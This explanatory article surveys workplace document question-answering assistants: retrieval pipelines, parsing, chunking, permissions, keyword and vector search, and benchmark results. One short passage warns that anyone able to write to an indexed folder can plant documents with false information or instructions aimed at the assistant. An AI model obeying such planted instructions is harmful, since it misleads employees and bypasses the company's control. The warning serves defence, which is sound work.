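# Answering questions from a company's documents with AI: search, synthesis, citation and error

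## What a workplace question-answering assistant does and where it can fail

A workplace question-answering assistant is software that takes an employee's question in ordinary language, searches the company's documents, messages and records, and writes an answer that cites its sources. Microsoft 365 Copilot is one example. Another is ChatGPT's company knowledge feature, which searches connected applications such as Slack (chat), SharePoint and Google Drive (files) and GitHub (code). OpenAI said in its October 2025 announcement, *Work smarter with your company knowledge in ChatGPT*, that it built the feature because workplace tools often do not connect to each other and the most accurate answer is often spread across several of them.

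These assistants descend from enterprise search, which *Searching the Enterprise* (Kruschwitz and Hull, 2017) defines broadly as the use of information retrieval technology to find information within organisations. An enterprise search engine returned a ranked list of documents, and the employee opened them and worked out the answer. In *Enterprise Search* (2004), Mukherjee and Mao, of the search company Verity, already expected users to want "something that represents an answer" rather than just a matching document. Language models now write that answer. This saves the employee the reading, but it also removes her chance to notice that a document was an old draft or that the list of results looked short.

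An invented company lets its assistant search a collection of 40,000 documents and nothing else. An employee asks which supplier contracts allow a price rise in 2027, and by how much. Twelve signed contracts do, but the assistant lists only nine. For one of the nine, it reports a cap of 5% and cites the original contract, although it also retrieved an amendment that sets the cap at 3%. For another, it gives the right cap but cites an unsigned draft. The assistant presents the suppliers and percentages in a tidy list with links and doesn't warn that the list may be incomplete, so the employee has no obvious reason to doubt it.

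### From the question to the answer

Before anyone asks a question, software extracts the text of each file and cuts it into passages, called chunks, because a forty-page contract covers too many subjects to match well against a one-line question. It then builds an index of the chunks. A keyword index records which words each chunk contains. A vector index stores each chunk's embedding, a long list of numbers that a model computes so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers.

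When the question arrives, the assistant searches the index. Keyword search, usually with a formula called BM25, ranks chunks by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. Vector search ranks them by how close their embeddings are to the query's embedding. Vector search is better at matching a query about a "price rise" to a clause headed "annual indexation", which may not contain those words, while keyword search is better for finding a contract number. Many assistants then rerank the results by scoring them again with a slower, more accurate model and keeping only the best.

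The assistant puts the surviving chunks and the question in the language model's prompt, and the model writes its answer from those chunks. The model receives no other part of the collection. The assistant also adds citations, which link statements in the answer to chunks and so to documents. This stage is demanding for the supplier question because the model has to match each amendment to its contract, work out whether the clause still applies in 2027, and choose the signed version to cite.

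Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, built a pipeline of this kind to resemble those in industry. Its four stages are chunking, retrieval, reranking and generation. Microsoft describes a similar process for Copilot, which takes the user's prompt, adds material from the organisation's data (a step Microsoft calls grounding), sends the enlarged prompt to the language model and returns the response. In agentic search, the model repeats part of this process several times, each time issuing a query, reading the results and deciding what to do next.

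### Why the model cannot answer from its training

A language model learns from text that its developer gathered before release, which normally does not include a company's supplier contracts. By default, OpenAI does not train its models on data from business workspaces, according to its help page *Company knowledge in ChatGPT*. On its support page *What information does Copilot use to answer my prompt?*, Microsoft makes a similar commitment about public models. *Benchmarking Deep Search over Heterogeneous Enterprise Data*, a Salesforce study by Choubey, Peng and colleagues (2025), reports that without search, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored zero on questions about a fictional company's people, customers and work products, although it had generated the company's documents.

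Training a model on the contracts would not solve the problem either. *EKRAG* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes corporate document repositories as frequently updated, and a trained model goes out of date when the next amendment is signed. It also cannot reliably show which document a figure came from. The same model would serve every employee, including those who have no right to see the contracts.

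Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, addressed the difficulty of updating a language model's general knowledge and tracing its sources, along with the invented facts known as hallucinations. They connected a language model to a searchable vector index of Wikipedia, so that it wrote from passages it had retrieved. They could update its answers about world leaders without retraining by replacing a 2016 index with a 2018 one. Their name for the method, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), now covers almost any system that searches a collection and gives the passages it finds to a language model.

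A model that retrieves documents can still draw on what it learned in training. Leung and colleagues asked their system for the total liabilities of a company called Artistic Creations at the end of 2019, a figure that the documents did not contain. The model took $150 million, subtracted an acquisition, a financing and an investment, added back a restructuring, and reported $85 million. The method came from its general knowledge of finance, and a hurried reader could mistake the result for an accountant's calculation.

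### How a company's collection differs from the web

Web search benefits from having many pages that answer a typical query, and links that show which of them people value. Mukherjee and Mao point out that a company query often has one right answer, which need not be a popular document, and that email systems and file stores seldom link to each other. Roughly 30% of crawled web pages formed a core in which every page could be reached from every other by following links, compared with about 10% on IBM's intranet. The figures are more than twenty years old, but the reason they differ still holds: people don't write company documents such as contract amendments to attract links.

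Much of the material is in chat and email rather than ordinary documents. For *EnterpriseRAG-Bench*, Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues (2026) built an artificial collection of about 500,000 items for a fictional technology company, including roughly 275,000 from Slack, 120,000 from email and 5,000 from the company wiki. Most of the team works at Onyx, which sells search software, and the proportions are the team's estimate for a typical firm rather than a count from a real one. The imbalance matters because decisions made in chat may never reach the wiki. Choubey and colleagues give the example of someone asking which coworkers commented on a document. The document's history lists some of them, but others gave their views in a Slack thread or a meeting.

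Companies also use project codenames and internal acronyms that outsiders don't understand. Sun and colleagues suggest that embedding models, which learn from public text, have had little exposure to these terms. The same person may appear under a full name in one system and a chat handle in another.

Misfiled documents and near-duplicates also make the right document harder to find. To make their artificial collection realistic, Sun and colleagues moved some documents into plausible but wrong folders and created near-duplicates in which a few facts differed. Contracts often produce near-duplicates, since a draft, the signed version and a later restatement can share almost every sentence and differ in one percentage. The team also took a sample of documents and computed the similarity of each to its ten nearest neighbours, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. The average was 0.83, against 0.69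 for a collection of web pages. A sample of Onyx's own documents also averaged 0.83, which suggests that the artificial collection is realistic in this respect, though Onyx is only one company. When documents are this similar, the search has little margin for ranking the right one above the others.

Finally, access differs from person to person. Microsoft builds an index of the whole organisation's content, but users get results only from content they already have permission to open, according to Microsoft's *Semantic index for Copilot*. OpenAI applies the same rule in ChatGPT. The rule is necessary, but it means that two employees can ask the same question and get different answers, and that a list can be short because the search correctly left out documents the user may not open. If the three missing supplier contracts were in a folder reserved for the legal department, the employee could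 not tell this from the nine entries on her screen.

### Four kinds of wrong answer

The three absent contracts are missed documents, meaning items that the answer needed but the assistant did not find or did not use. Questions about more than one thing are especially prone to this error. Leung and colleagues asked about the financing of two companies, Vanguard Media Group in 2019 and Energex Corp. in 2021, and every top-ranked chunk concerned only one of them. An assistant can also miss documents by ending its search too early. *SlackBench* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the chat, code and documents of simulated research projects. It describes how an agent asked for the last meeting between two collaborators may find a date in one channel, check the messages around it, and answer. The agent misses a later meeting recorded in another channel, so its answer is wrong even though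 the evidence for it is real.

Recall measures the share of the needed documents or facts that the assistant found, and precision measures the share of what it returned that is relevant or correct. An assistant can raise its recall by returning more, but this usually lowers precision, and returning only what is certain to protect precision means missing more of what is needed. Kruschwitz and Hull observe that web search aims for high precision, while inside a company recall is often at least as important. In the supplier question, for example, an employee who opens the nine contracts can find a wrong entry among them, but nothing in them leads her to a tenth. She also cannot calculate recall, because she does not know how many contracts there were to find.

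The 5% cap is a different kind of error, because the assistant had the information it needed. It is an example of unsupported synthesis, a statement drawn from several sources that, read together, do not justify it. The original contract supports 5% on its own, but read with its amendment it supports 3%. In such cases the individual sources can be genuine, and the error comes from how the model combines them. One answer that Leung and colleagues collected merged the cases of two defendants and, in response to a question about a sentence, gave a right of appeal. Choubey and colleagues gave models exactly the evidence each question required, but the models still inferred that people discussing an earlier release of a product had worked on it. Li and colleagues found that agents treated plans as finished work. When asked about a section of a paper that the team had only proposed, an agent may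 invent its contents from nearby analysis files.

Provenance is where a statement came from, including the document, its version, its author and its date. The assistant gets this wrong when it cites the unsigned draft. The percentage is correct, but a draft isn't binding, so an employee can't rely on it in a negotiation. The entry with the 5% cap has a worse provenance problem, because its link leads to a genuine clause that contains the figure 5%. OpenAI advises users to verify answers through the citations, but doing so here would falsely reassure them.

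When the documents do not contain the answer, the assistant should decline to answer and explain why, which is called abstention. Leung and colleagues asked how much a company called Green Fields had raised through large-scale financing in December 2018. The retrieved text covered 2018 but not fundraising, and the system replied that the company "did not raise any funds", treating missing information as evidence that no fundraising took place. Questions with a false premise can lead to the same mistake. Li and colleagues asked whether the team had solved a problem with the service OpenRouter. OpenAI's GPT 6.1 Sol answered yes and described the workaround, noting only at the end that it was for a problem with Grok, another company's model. It never established that the OpenRouter problem did not exist.

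A strict rule against answering without a direct match would not fix this. Li and colleagues also describe an agent that looked for a team member "reluctant to take on work", found no message with those words, and gave no answer, although the chat contained a clear pattern of declined tasks and missed deadlines. The supplier question falls between these cases. The documents contain the answer, but the assistant had no proof that it had found all of it, so it should have added a warning that the nine entries might be incomplete.

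### How an early error passes into later steps

Leung and colleagues write that errors "early in the pipeline beget later ones". In one of their examples, a document recorded that Sunrise Holidays introduced an online booking platform in April 2019. The chunking step cut the text just after that sentence. The search then retrieved the next chunk, from the correct document, which mentioned "this user-friendly platform" without describing it. Asked what the platform was, the model answered that the documents did not specify it. The answer was wrong because the description was in text the model had not received, but to the user it would have looked like a careful abstention.

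In another case, the error occurred after the search, during reranking. The question was which of two defendants, H. Price or G. Torres, had received the longer sentence. The search found passages giving both defendants' sentences, but the reranker scored the one about Price too low to pass on to the model. The model received only the passage about Torres's four-year sentence, so it answered Torres, although Price had received eight years.

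The same thing can happen to a supplier contract. Suppose the chunking step separates a price clause from the page with the supplier's name, so that the clause refers only to "the Supplier". The search ranks the clause below others that match the question better and doesn't pass it to the model. The model then writes a list without that contract. A citation check passes because it examines only the entries in the list, and no later step has the information needed to detect the omission.

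A wrong answer alone is therefore a poor guide to what needs repair. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of failure. In a retrieval failure, no chunk from the right document comes back. In a packing failure, the needed evidence does not reach the final prompt. In a generation failure, the evidence is in the prompt and the model still answers wrongly. The paper argues against merging these into one accuracy figure because they need different repairs. The 5% cap is a generation failure, so retrieving more documents would not fix it and could even make the model's task harder. The three absent contracts could be retrieval or packing failures, and telling which requires a record of what each stage passed on. Diagnosis is difficult even with such a record. Leung and colleagues gave their annotators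 the retrieved chunks, the reranked chunks and the whole corpus, and their automatic classifier still agreed with the annotators about the responsible stage in fewer than six cases out of ten.

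## Preparing the documents: parsing, splitting, version records and permissions

### Connecting the sources

An assistant can search a company's files in two ways. It can copy them into its own index ahead of time through a connector, a program that logs in to SharePoint, Slack or the contract archive and downloads the documents. Or it can send each query to the source's own search function. These live queries reach the current files and leave access control to the source, but they work only as well as the source's search.

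A lack of machine-readable text can severely limit search. In *TreasuryQA Bench*, Tambi, Shayegan and colleagues (2026) tested ten agents on 1,435 scanned volumes of US Treasury records in a replica of Dropbox. Dropbox's search matches file names and file text, but these scans had no machine-readable text, so the agents could search only by name. They usually found a volume within a minute because the names included the document type and year. Names like "scan_0047.pdf" would not have helped them.

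Copying the documents lets the company choose its own parser and search method, but the company then has to keep the copy current and reproduce every source's permissions. It also has to check the log for skipped files, because connectors commonly skip files that are too large, password-protected or in an unsupported format. If nobody checks, every later answer will be produced without those files.

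### Turning pages into text

A parser extracts the text from a document and tries to recover its headings and reading order. A Word file stores text directly, but a PDF often stores characters with their positions on the page, so the parser has to work out which of them form a paragraph, a column or a table. A scan is a picture, so the parser first has to use optical character recognition (OCR) to convert the shapes of letters and digits into characters.

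Tables cause the most trouble, because the meaning of a number depends on headers that may be far from it. Suppose a supplier contract has a schedule with two pairs of columns. The columns under "Maximum price rise (euros per 100 units)" show 5 for 2026 and 3 for 2027, and those under "Minimum order (thousands of units)" show 40 and 60. An employee asks how much the price may rise in 2027.

| What the parser did | Text the model receives | Likely answer |
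|---|---|---|
| Kept everything | Maximum price rise, euros per 100 units, 2027: 3 | €3 per 100 units |
| Lost the unit | Maximum price rise, 2027: 3 | 3% |
| Lost the upper header | 2026: 5; 2027: 3; 2026: 40; 2027: 60 | 3 or 60, with no way to tell which |
| Shifted the columns by one | Maximum price rise, euros per 100 units, 2027: 5 | €5 per 100 units |

If 100 units cost €20, a €3 rise is 15%, so "3%" is too low by a factor of five. The citation would still lead to the correct page.

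*OfficeQA Pro* (Opsahl-Ong, Singhvi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much parsing matters on real tables of this kind. The team works at Databricks, which sells a parser. The benchmark has 133 questions about 89,000 pages of US Treasury Bulletins, and the bulletins up to 1996 are scans. One table from 1990 has a "Total" column under "Currency", with $297.5 billion outstanding, and another under "Coin", with $19.6 billion. A parser that drops the upper header leaves two columns called "Total".

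In March 2026, agents that received the bulletins as PDFs answered 34.1% of the questions correctly on average, with scores ranging from 18.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 48.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. When the agents received text already structured by Databricks' parser, the average rose to 46.6%, and the average time per question fell from 23.6 minutes to 3.9. The paper's abstract gives a smaller relative gain of 16.1%, which matches the results for agents that were given the right pages and did not have to search. Parsing probably helps more when agents have to search, because they can scan text quickly but must convert pictures page by page.

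Parsing does not account for all the errors. The best agent scored only 66.9% even when it had the right pages, already parsed. The questions are hard for people too. Three annotators who had helped write the benchmark averaged 34.6% on a sample of 30 questions, some from an easier set, when they had to search the whole archive. The agents averaged 50.0% on the same sample when working with PDFs.

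Opsahl-Ong and colleagues also ran one agent design on the output of three parsers. Average accuracy was 50.4% with Databricks' parser, 38.4% with the open-source Docling and 31.1% with the commercial product unstructured.io. Databricks designed the test and its own parser came first, so the ranking is weak evidence about which parser to buy. The 19-point spread is still a good reason for a company to compare parsers on its own files.

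Newer models do better, though the tests differ too much to show a trend. OpenAI's *Databricks brings GPT‑5.5 to enterprise agent workflows* (2026) reports a score of 50% for GPT-5.5 on OfficeQA Pro in May 2026. In August 2026, Databricks reported results for its own agent, Genie, on a second version of the benchmark. Genie scored 24 points higher on average than the same models in their default set-ups, and its best score was 60%. Genie uses Databricks' parser but also differs from the default set-ups in other ways, so the parser's share of the gain is unknown. On *TreasuryQA Bench* in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 64.8% of attempts and Gemini 4 Argon in 60.0%. Every agent in that test could use a parser from Reducto, which released the benchmark jointly with Veris AI, where Tambi and colleagues work.

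Misread digits were still the most common cause of failure there, at 36% of failed attempts. They affected 7% of answers on clear scans and 56% on very blurry ones. The correct answer to one question, the balance of the states' unemployment accounts in 1945, was $6,679,298,407.45. In 16 of 30 attempts, the agents answered $6,679,296,407.45 because a faint 8 looked like a 6. They could have caught the error by subtracting withdrawals from receipts in the same table, which gives the correct figure. A company can run the same kind of check when it prepares its documents, by recalculating the totals in each table and having a person review any that don't match.

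*Benchmarking Complex Multimodal Document Processing Pipelines* (Singh and Raj, 2026) found a much weaker link between parsing and answers. Its benchmark, EnterpriseDocBench, scores parsing from 0 to 1 by how faithfully the extracted text, tables and layout match a reference. General documents, mostly academic papers, averaged 0.92, while financial filings full of tables averaged 0.41. But a document's parsing score correlated only weakly with how well search worked (0.14, where 1 is a perfect relationship) and with answer quality (0.17).

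The study's design explains at least part of this. Singh and Raj used text that the source repositories had already extracted, so they did not compare parsers. Many of their questions also asked for a paper's main contribution, which a garbled table would rarely change. In OfficeQA Pro, a single wrong digit makes an answer wrong. Singh and Raj also cite an earlier study, OHR-Bench, in which even the best OCR lowered F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, by about 14%. The value of better parsing therefore seems to depend on the questions. It should matter a lot for questions about price schedules and much less for finding the travel policy.

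### Text extraction or page images

Some systems avoid the complicated parsing step by storing a picture of each page. They compute an embedding from the picture and pass the picture to a model that can read images. This preserves charts and layout.

*MM-BizRAG* (Bhathena, Jhaveri and colleagues, 2026), a paper by a team mostly from JPMorgan Chase, compares two systems of this type, ColPali and VisRAG, with plain text extraction and with the team's own system. The team's system first sorts documents by layout. In reports, it separates the text from the tables and pictures, has a language model describe each table and picture, and leaves a placeholder in the text so that it can later put the item back in its original position. It keeps each slide whole, storing the image with a written description. The scores below are recall, which here means the share of the facts in a reference answer that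 an LLM judge also found in the system's answer.

| Documents | Text only | Page images only | MM-BizRAG, best variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial reports | 60.3% | 46.0–49.3% | 82.4% |
| Slides | 67.8% | 78.8–83.6% | 89.9% |

Page images did better than plain text on slides and worse on reports. On report questions that depended on running text, plain extraction scored 85.1% and ColPali, which retrieves page images, scored 37.7%. On questions about charts, ColPali scored 62.4% and plain extraction 50.8%. The MM-BizRAG variants also rewrote queries and reranked results, so their lead may not be entirely due to how they handle layout. All the systems used GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, to write the answers.

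The gain was smaller on JPMorgan Chase's own documents. Across 1,908 questions, the variant the team recommends for everyday use scored 88.1%, compared with 83.7% for plain text. It was slightly worse on questions about running text (89.5% against 90.1%) and far better on questions about pictures (83.2% against 69.0%). A company whose documents are mostly prose can therefore start with plain text extraction, but one with many slides and charts should also keep the page images, because a text-only index may leave out pictures completely. The structured text in OfficeQA Pro left out all figures, so agents struggled with questions about them.

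Dense drawings are still difficult for current models. Artificial Analysis' *Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark* (2026) gives agents architectural drawings, engineering schematics and clinical scans. In November 2026, the best model, Claude Fable 5.2, met 57% of the harder grading criteria, weighted by importance. The agents also had to produce reports, spreadsheets and slides, so the score measures more than how well they read the source material.

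### Choosing the size of a chunk

A small chunk usually covers one subject, so its embedding represents that subject well, and more small chunks fit in the prompt. But small chunks can separate a statement from the words that explain it, as happened with the Sunrise Holidays booking platform. A large chunk keeps a price clause together with its exceptions and definitions, but its embedding has to represent several subjects, so it matches a narrow question less well. Much of the text it adds to the prompt is also irrelevant.

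Developers measure chunks in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. A token is about three quarters of an English word. Singh and Raj used chunks of 512 tokens, and Opsahl-Ong and colleagues used 1,024. *KARL* (2026), a Databricks paper on training search agents, used passages of about 100 words for encyclopedia text, whole pages for financial reports and up to 2,048 tokens for software documentation. None of these tests varied only the chunk size, so they do not show which size is best. For contracts, a sensible start is to split the text at clause numbers and keep each table whole or, if a table is split, repeat its header row in every part.

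If neighbouring chunks overlap, a sentence cut off in one is usually complete in the next. Singh and Raj repeated 64 tokens between chunks, and Opsahl-Ong and colleagues repeated 128. However, overlap makes the index larger and produces some near-identical search results.

The assistant can also answer from a different unit of text than the one it searched. When a table description matches a query, one variant of MM-BizRAG finds the passage that contained the table and gives the model both. This combines the precise matching of a small chunk with the context of a large one.

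### Adding context to each chunk

A chunk that reads "the Supplier may raise prices by no more than 3%" could come from any of hundreds of contracts. A line at the top can identify it: "Contract 1182, Amendment 2, signed 4 March 2025, clause 7, Prices". The search can then match the contract number, and the model's input shows that the text comes from an amendment.

Opsahl-Ong and colleagues tested this on the Treasury Bulletins. With vector search over plain chunks, their agents scored 27% lower in relative terms than with file search, which looks for exact words in the parsed files. Often a chunk held the middle of a table while the header was in another chunk. They then added to each chunk the document's name and date, the page number and header, and any table and section titles. Accuracy rose by 21% on average, and the agents needed about 44% fewer tool calls. GPT-5.4 improved from 39.1%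 to 49.6%, and Claude Opus 4.6 from 45.9% to 49.6%.

Most of this information is available once the parser has run, so adding it takes little extra work. But if the parser gets a heading wrong, every chunk under that heading will be mislabelled.

### Losing text through truncation

Some systems index only the beginning of each document, because this is cheaper or because the embedding model accepts a limited amount of text. BrowseComp-Plus, a public benchmark of about 100,000 web documents, indexes the first 512 tokens of each, or roughly 400 words. *KARL*, a paper from Databricks, reports that these openings contain 86.5% of the evidence needed to answer the benchmark's questions. No query can retrieve the other 13.5%, because it is not in the index. The Databricks team kept this limit so that its scores would remain comparable with published ones. For its own benchmark of internal company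 notes, it indexed the first 2,048 tokens.

Contracts would probably lose more than web pages do, because a web article tends to state its subject early, while a contract opens with the parties and definitions and may put its prices in a schedule at the end. In a forty-page contract, 2,048 tokens cover only the first few pages. The contract would still be counted as indexed, so the loss is easy to overlook. Comparing the amount of text in the index with the amount the parser extracted would reveal it.

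Truncation can also happen later. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues cut each tool result in their own agent at 25,000 characters to avoid overfilling the prompt. Dropbox's function for fetching a file's text refuses files over 5 megabytes, a limit that 582 of the 1,435 Treasury volumes exceeded.

### Recording dates, status and versions

Metadata is information about a document, such as its author, date, status and version. The system can use it to exclude unsigned drafts from a search and to show which version a citation refers to. It also gives the model a basis for choosing between conflicting versions.

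The metadata that arrives with a file is often misleading. A modification date may change when someone re-saves a 2021 contract in 2026, and the "author" of a scan may be whoever operated the scanner. A contract index therefore needs separate fields for the date of the file, the date of signature and the date from which the terms apply. A contract's status is most reliable when it comes from a system that records it, such as the company's electronic signature system. A language model can extract missing fields from the text, but the index should mark those values as extracted so that someone can check them. Bhathena and colleagues use a model to write a descriptive title from the first page or two when a file has a name like "123.pdf".

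The index should also record how documents relate. Without a link from the amendment to the original contract, the 3% cap and the 5% cap appear in two documents connected only by the supplier's name, and an assistant may find one without retrieving the other.

Dates alone do not guarantee that a model will use the latest figure. The Treasury Bulletin of December 2013 revised several figures from the September issue. In such cases, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues' agents often stopped at the first plausible value, although they were instructed to use the most recent. A company could avoid this by removing old versions from the index, but then the assistant could not say what the cap was in 2024. It is better to keep old versions, mark them "superseded", and search them only when a question concerns the past.

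### Keeping the index current

Each chunk in the index also needs an identifier for its source document, so that old text can be removed when the document changes. If a contract had 34 chunks and its new version has 30, an update that overwrites the first 30 leaves four old chunks that the search can still return. It is safer to delete every chunk with that identifier and then add the new ones.

Connectors detect changes by receiving notifications from the source or by comparing the source with the index on a schedule. Notifications are fast but can fail to arrive. Scheduled comparisons find the changes that notifications missed, but if they run nightly, an amendment signed in the morning may not reach the index until that night. Using both methods covers most cases. If the delay matters, the assistant can show when each source was last synced.

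A company may be legally obliged to delete a document, but the text can survive in generated table descriptions, summaries and stored answers, which must be deleted too. A simple test is to add a file with a distinctive phrase, time how long the phrase takes to appear in answers, then delete the file and time how long the phrase takes to disappear.

Before a company can switch to a new embedding model, it has to recompute all its embeddings, because embeddings from different models are not comparable.

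### Filtering by permission

The assistant has to enforce each user's permissions, either before or after the search. Suppose the search returns the 20 best chunks for the supplier question, but the employee is allowed to open only two of them. Filtering afterwards leaves her with those two, even if ten contracts she could read ranked just below the top 20. If the assistant filters first, the search ranks only chunks she is allowed to open, so she can read all 20 results.

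Filtering beforehand requires a copy of the access list on every chunk, and some vector indexes become slower or miss matches when the filter excludes most of the collection. The copy can also be out of date. If an employee leaves the legal department on Monday and the index refreshes its lists on Friday, she can query legal files for four more days. Her replacement gets incomplete answers over the same period. Storing the group's name on each chunk and looking up its members when a question arrives fixes this case, but it doesn't help when someone changes the permissions of the file itself.

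Filtering afterwards can use current permissions, because it is practical to ask the source system about 20 chunks but not about a million. The two methods work well together, with the stored lists narrowing the search and a live check then removing anything the user has since lost access to. That check has to happen before the text reaches the model, because a model told to keep a passage secret may still reveal it.

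Filtering by permission can correctly give two employees different lists of contracts, so the assistant can describe each list as covering "the contracts you can open". The company should decide whether the assistant also mentions that other contracts exist, because a contract's existence can itself be confidential. The assistant must not reuse a lawyer's stored answer when a buyer asks the same question. A summary of several documents should be available only to people who may read all of them.

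### Files that too many people can open

Permission filtering applies the company's existing permissions, including the mistaken ones. For example, someone may have shared a salary spreadsheet years ago through a link that works for every employee. Few people would have come across it in its folder, but an assistant can find it as soon as an employee asks what a colleague earns. The filter correctly lets the file through because the employee has permission to open it, even though nobody meant to give her access.

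Before launch, the company should list the files that everyone can open and search them for subjects such as pay, health, dismissals and acquisitions. It can leave doubtful folders out of the index until their owners have reviewed them. Testing with an ordinary employee's account reveals more than testing with an administrator's, which can open nearly everything and so cannot show which files are exposed by mistake.

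Anyone who can save a file to an indexed folder or send an email to an indexed mailbox can add text that the model may read. A planted document can contain false information or instructions to the assistant, so the company should also restrict who can write to the sources it treats as authoritative.

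## Searching once: keyword search, vector search and missed documents

The simplest assistant searches its index once per question and gives the language model the top results, usually five to ten chunks. Whether a needed chunk is among them depends on how the search scores it, and keyword and vector search score chunks very differently.

### Keyword search

BM25 scores a chunk by adding up a contribution from each query word that the chunk contains. In a common version of the formula, each word contributes:

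IDF × f × (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × L / A))

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the chunk, L is the chunk's length, A is the average chunk length, and k₁ and b are constants. IDF, or inverse document frequency, measures how rare the word is. If the index has N chunks and n of them contain the word, then:

IDF = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

Suppose the invented company's index has 200,000 chunks, of which 60,000 contain "price" and 300 contain "indexation". The IDF is 1.2 for "price" and 6.5 for "indexation", so the rare word counts more than five times as much. A contract number that occurs in only five chunks has an IDF of 10.5, which is why keyword search is good at finding contract numbers.

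The constant k₁ limits how much repeating a word raises a chunk's score. At the usual k₁ value of 1.2, in a chunk of average length, one occurrence of a word multiplies its IDF by 1, two by 1.38 and ten by 1.96, and the multiplier always stays below 2.2. Without this limit, a chunk containing "price" twenty times would outrank one containing "price" and "indexation" once each.

The constant b corrects for chunk length, because a longer chunk is more likely to contain a search word by chance. With k1 at 1.2 and b at 0.75, a single occurrence in a chunk of twice the average length counts 0.71 times as much as one in a chunk of average length. *From BM25 to Corrective RAG* (Akarsu, Karaman and Mierbach, 2026) describes these values as the standard defaults.

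The formula doesn't define what counts as a word. An index that splits text only at spaces treats "indexation" and "indexation," as different words, and one that splits at every punctuation mark breaks the contract number "SC-1182/B" into three pieces. It helps to check how the index splits a few of the company's own identifiers before blaming the search method.

### Vector search

Every embedding from a given model is a list with the same number of entries. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, which several of the tests below use, produces 3,072 numbers. The search compares the question's list q with a chunk's list d by cosine similarity, (q · d) / (|q| × |d|). It multiplies the numbers in matching positions, adds up the products and divides the sum by the product of the two vectors' lengths. If each list had only two numbers, a question at (3, 4) and a chunk at (4, 3) would have a similarity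 of 24 / 25, or 0.96, while a chunk at (4, −3) would score 0. The maximum is 1, for vectors that point in the same direction.

The model embeds each text separately, so it can embed the chunks in advance. When a question arrives, it has to embed only the question. Searches of large indexes usually save more time by comparing the question's vector with only some of the stored vectors, but they may miss a close match.

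A single vector also has to represent everything in a chunk. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025) argues that vectors of a given length cannot produce every possible combination of top results, however good the model. On LIMIT, a test built around this problem, BM25 came close to a perfect score and leading embedding models did badly. *Latent Terms* (2026) repeated the test and got the same outcome, with BM25's recall at least 94%. These results are evidence that such failures can happen, but the test is deliberately artificial, so it doesn't measure how often they happen in a company.

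### Hybrid search and reranking

Hybrid search runs both methods and merges the two lists. It cannot simply add the scores, because BM25 scores have no upper limit and cosine similarity never exceeds 1. Reciprocal rank fusion (RRF) avoids the problem by using only each document's position in the lists:

RRF score = 1 / (60 + keyword rank) + 1 / (60 + vector rank)

A document that ranks 1st in one list and 40th in the other scores 1/61 + 1/100, or 0.0264. One that ranks 5th in both scores 1/65 + 1/65, or 0.0308, so it ranks higher in the combined list. The constant 60 makes the formula favour agreement between the lists over a single high rank. With a constant below about 4, the first document would rank higher.

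This preference for agreement has a drawback. If keyword search ranks a clause first because of its contract number and vector search does not return it, the clause scores 0.0164. A chunk that ranks 60th in both lists scores 0.0167 and ranks above it.

The main alternative to RRF is to rescale both sets of scores to the same range and average them. In a test on financial filings by Akarsu and colleagues, an equal-weight average put the right document in the top five for 72.6% of questions, compared with 69.5% for RRF. Lowering the RRF constant from 60 to 10 raised RRF's result to 71.6%. The best setting probably differs between collections, and trying a few takes little work.

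A reranker then rescores the merged results. It usually reads the question and a chunk together, so it can use details that embedding them separately can lose, such as whether a price clause applies to 2024 or 2027. But it has to run on every chunk separately for each question, so in practice it is limited to a few dozen candidates. It also cannot recover a document that the first search did not return.

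### Results on a fictional company's documents

In May 2026, Sun and colleagues compared keyword and vector search on EnterpriseRAG-Bench, their artificial collection of 511,962 documents from nine types of source. The benchmark has 500 questions, and each search returned ten documents per question. A third system, an agent with shell tools (commands that list, search and read files), could return any number. GPT-5.4 wrote the answers for all three systems.

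Keyword search found 68.4% of the gold documents, the agent 55.8% and vector search 46.0%. Answer accuracy followed the same order, at 68.8%, 60.6% and 51.4%. The table gives document recall for the eight question types that have gold documents.

| Question type | Questions | Keyword | Vector | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple lookup in one document | 175 | 77.7% | 48.6% | 61.7% |
| Roundabout wording, few shared words | 125 | 43.2% | 24.8% | 29.6% |
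| Distant parts of one long document | 40 | 90.0% | 57.5% | 75.0% |
| Several documents on one project | 40 | 65.5% | 49.2% | 43.2% |
| Conditions that rule out similar documents | 30 | 85.0% | 83.3% | 78.3% |
| Documents that contradict each other | 20 | 82.5% | 55.0% | 72.5% |
| Every relevant document needed | 20 | 46.5% | 33.4% | 59.0% |
| Informal or off-topic documents | 20 | 90.0% | 75.0% | 100.0% |

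In the second row, keyword search beat vector search, which found only a quarter of the documents. This is surprising because the team designed these questions to share few words with the documents, which should favour vector search. One reason may be that the team also told the model that wrote the questions to use fewer qualifiers and details. That made the questions vaguer as well as differently worded, and any search does worse on vague questions. The result is therefore weak evidence about how well vector search handles synonyms. When questions came with many specific conditions, vector search almost caught up with keyword search.

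Sun and colleagues suggest two explanations for the overall gap. One is that embedding models have seen little internal vocabulary and few tickets, customer records or work chats. The other is that vector search may suit broad exploration better than looking up a particular document. To support the second, they note that vector search did better on broad questions about the whole company, with 60% correct against 50%, but there were only ten such questions, so the difference is one answer. The high similarity of neighbouring documents, 0.83 against 0.69 for web pages, probably contributes to the gap too. The team did not test any of these explanations separately.

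The collection is artificial, so its scores are a limited guide to how well search would work at a real company. A language model wrote both the documents and the questions, and it may have used more consistent vocabulary than employees do, which would help keyword search. The team acknowledges that its chat threads stay on topic far more than real ones, and that the collection represents one kind of technology company. Slack chat makes up 56% of the documents, but only 17% of the questions with gold documents need one from Slack.

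Onyx has a commercial interest in the benchmark, and its product ranks first on Sun and colleagues' leaderboard, which is a reason for caution about the product rankings. The comparison of plain keyword and vector search is less of a concern because Onyx has no obvious stake in which does better.

### The effect of a larger collection

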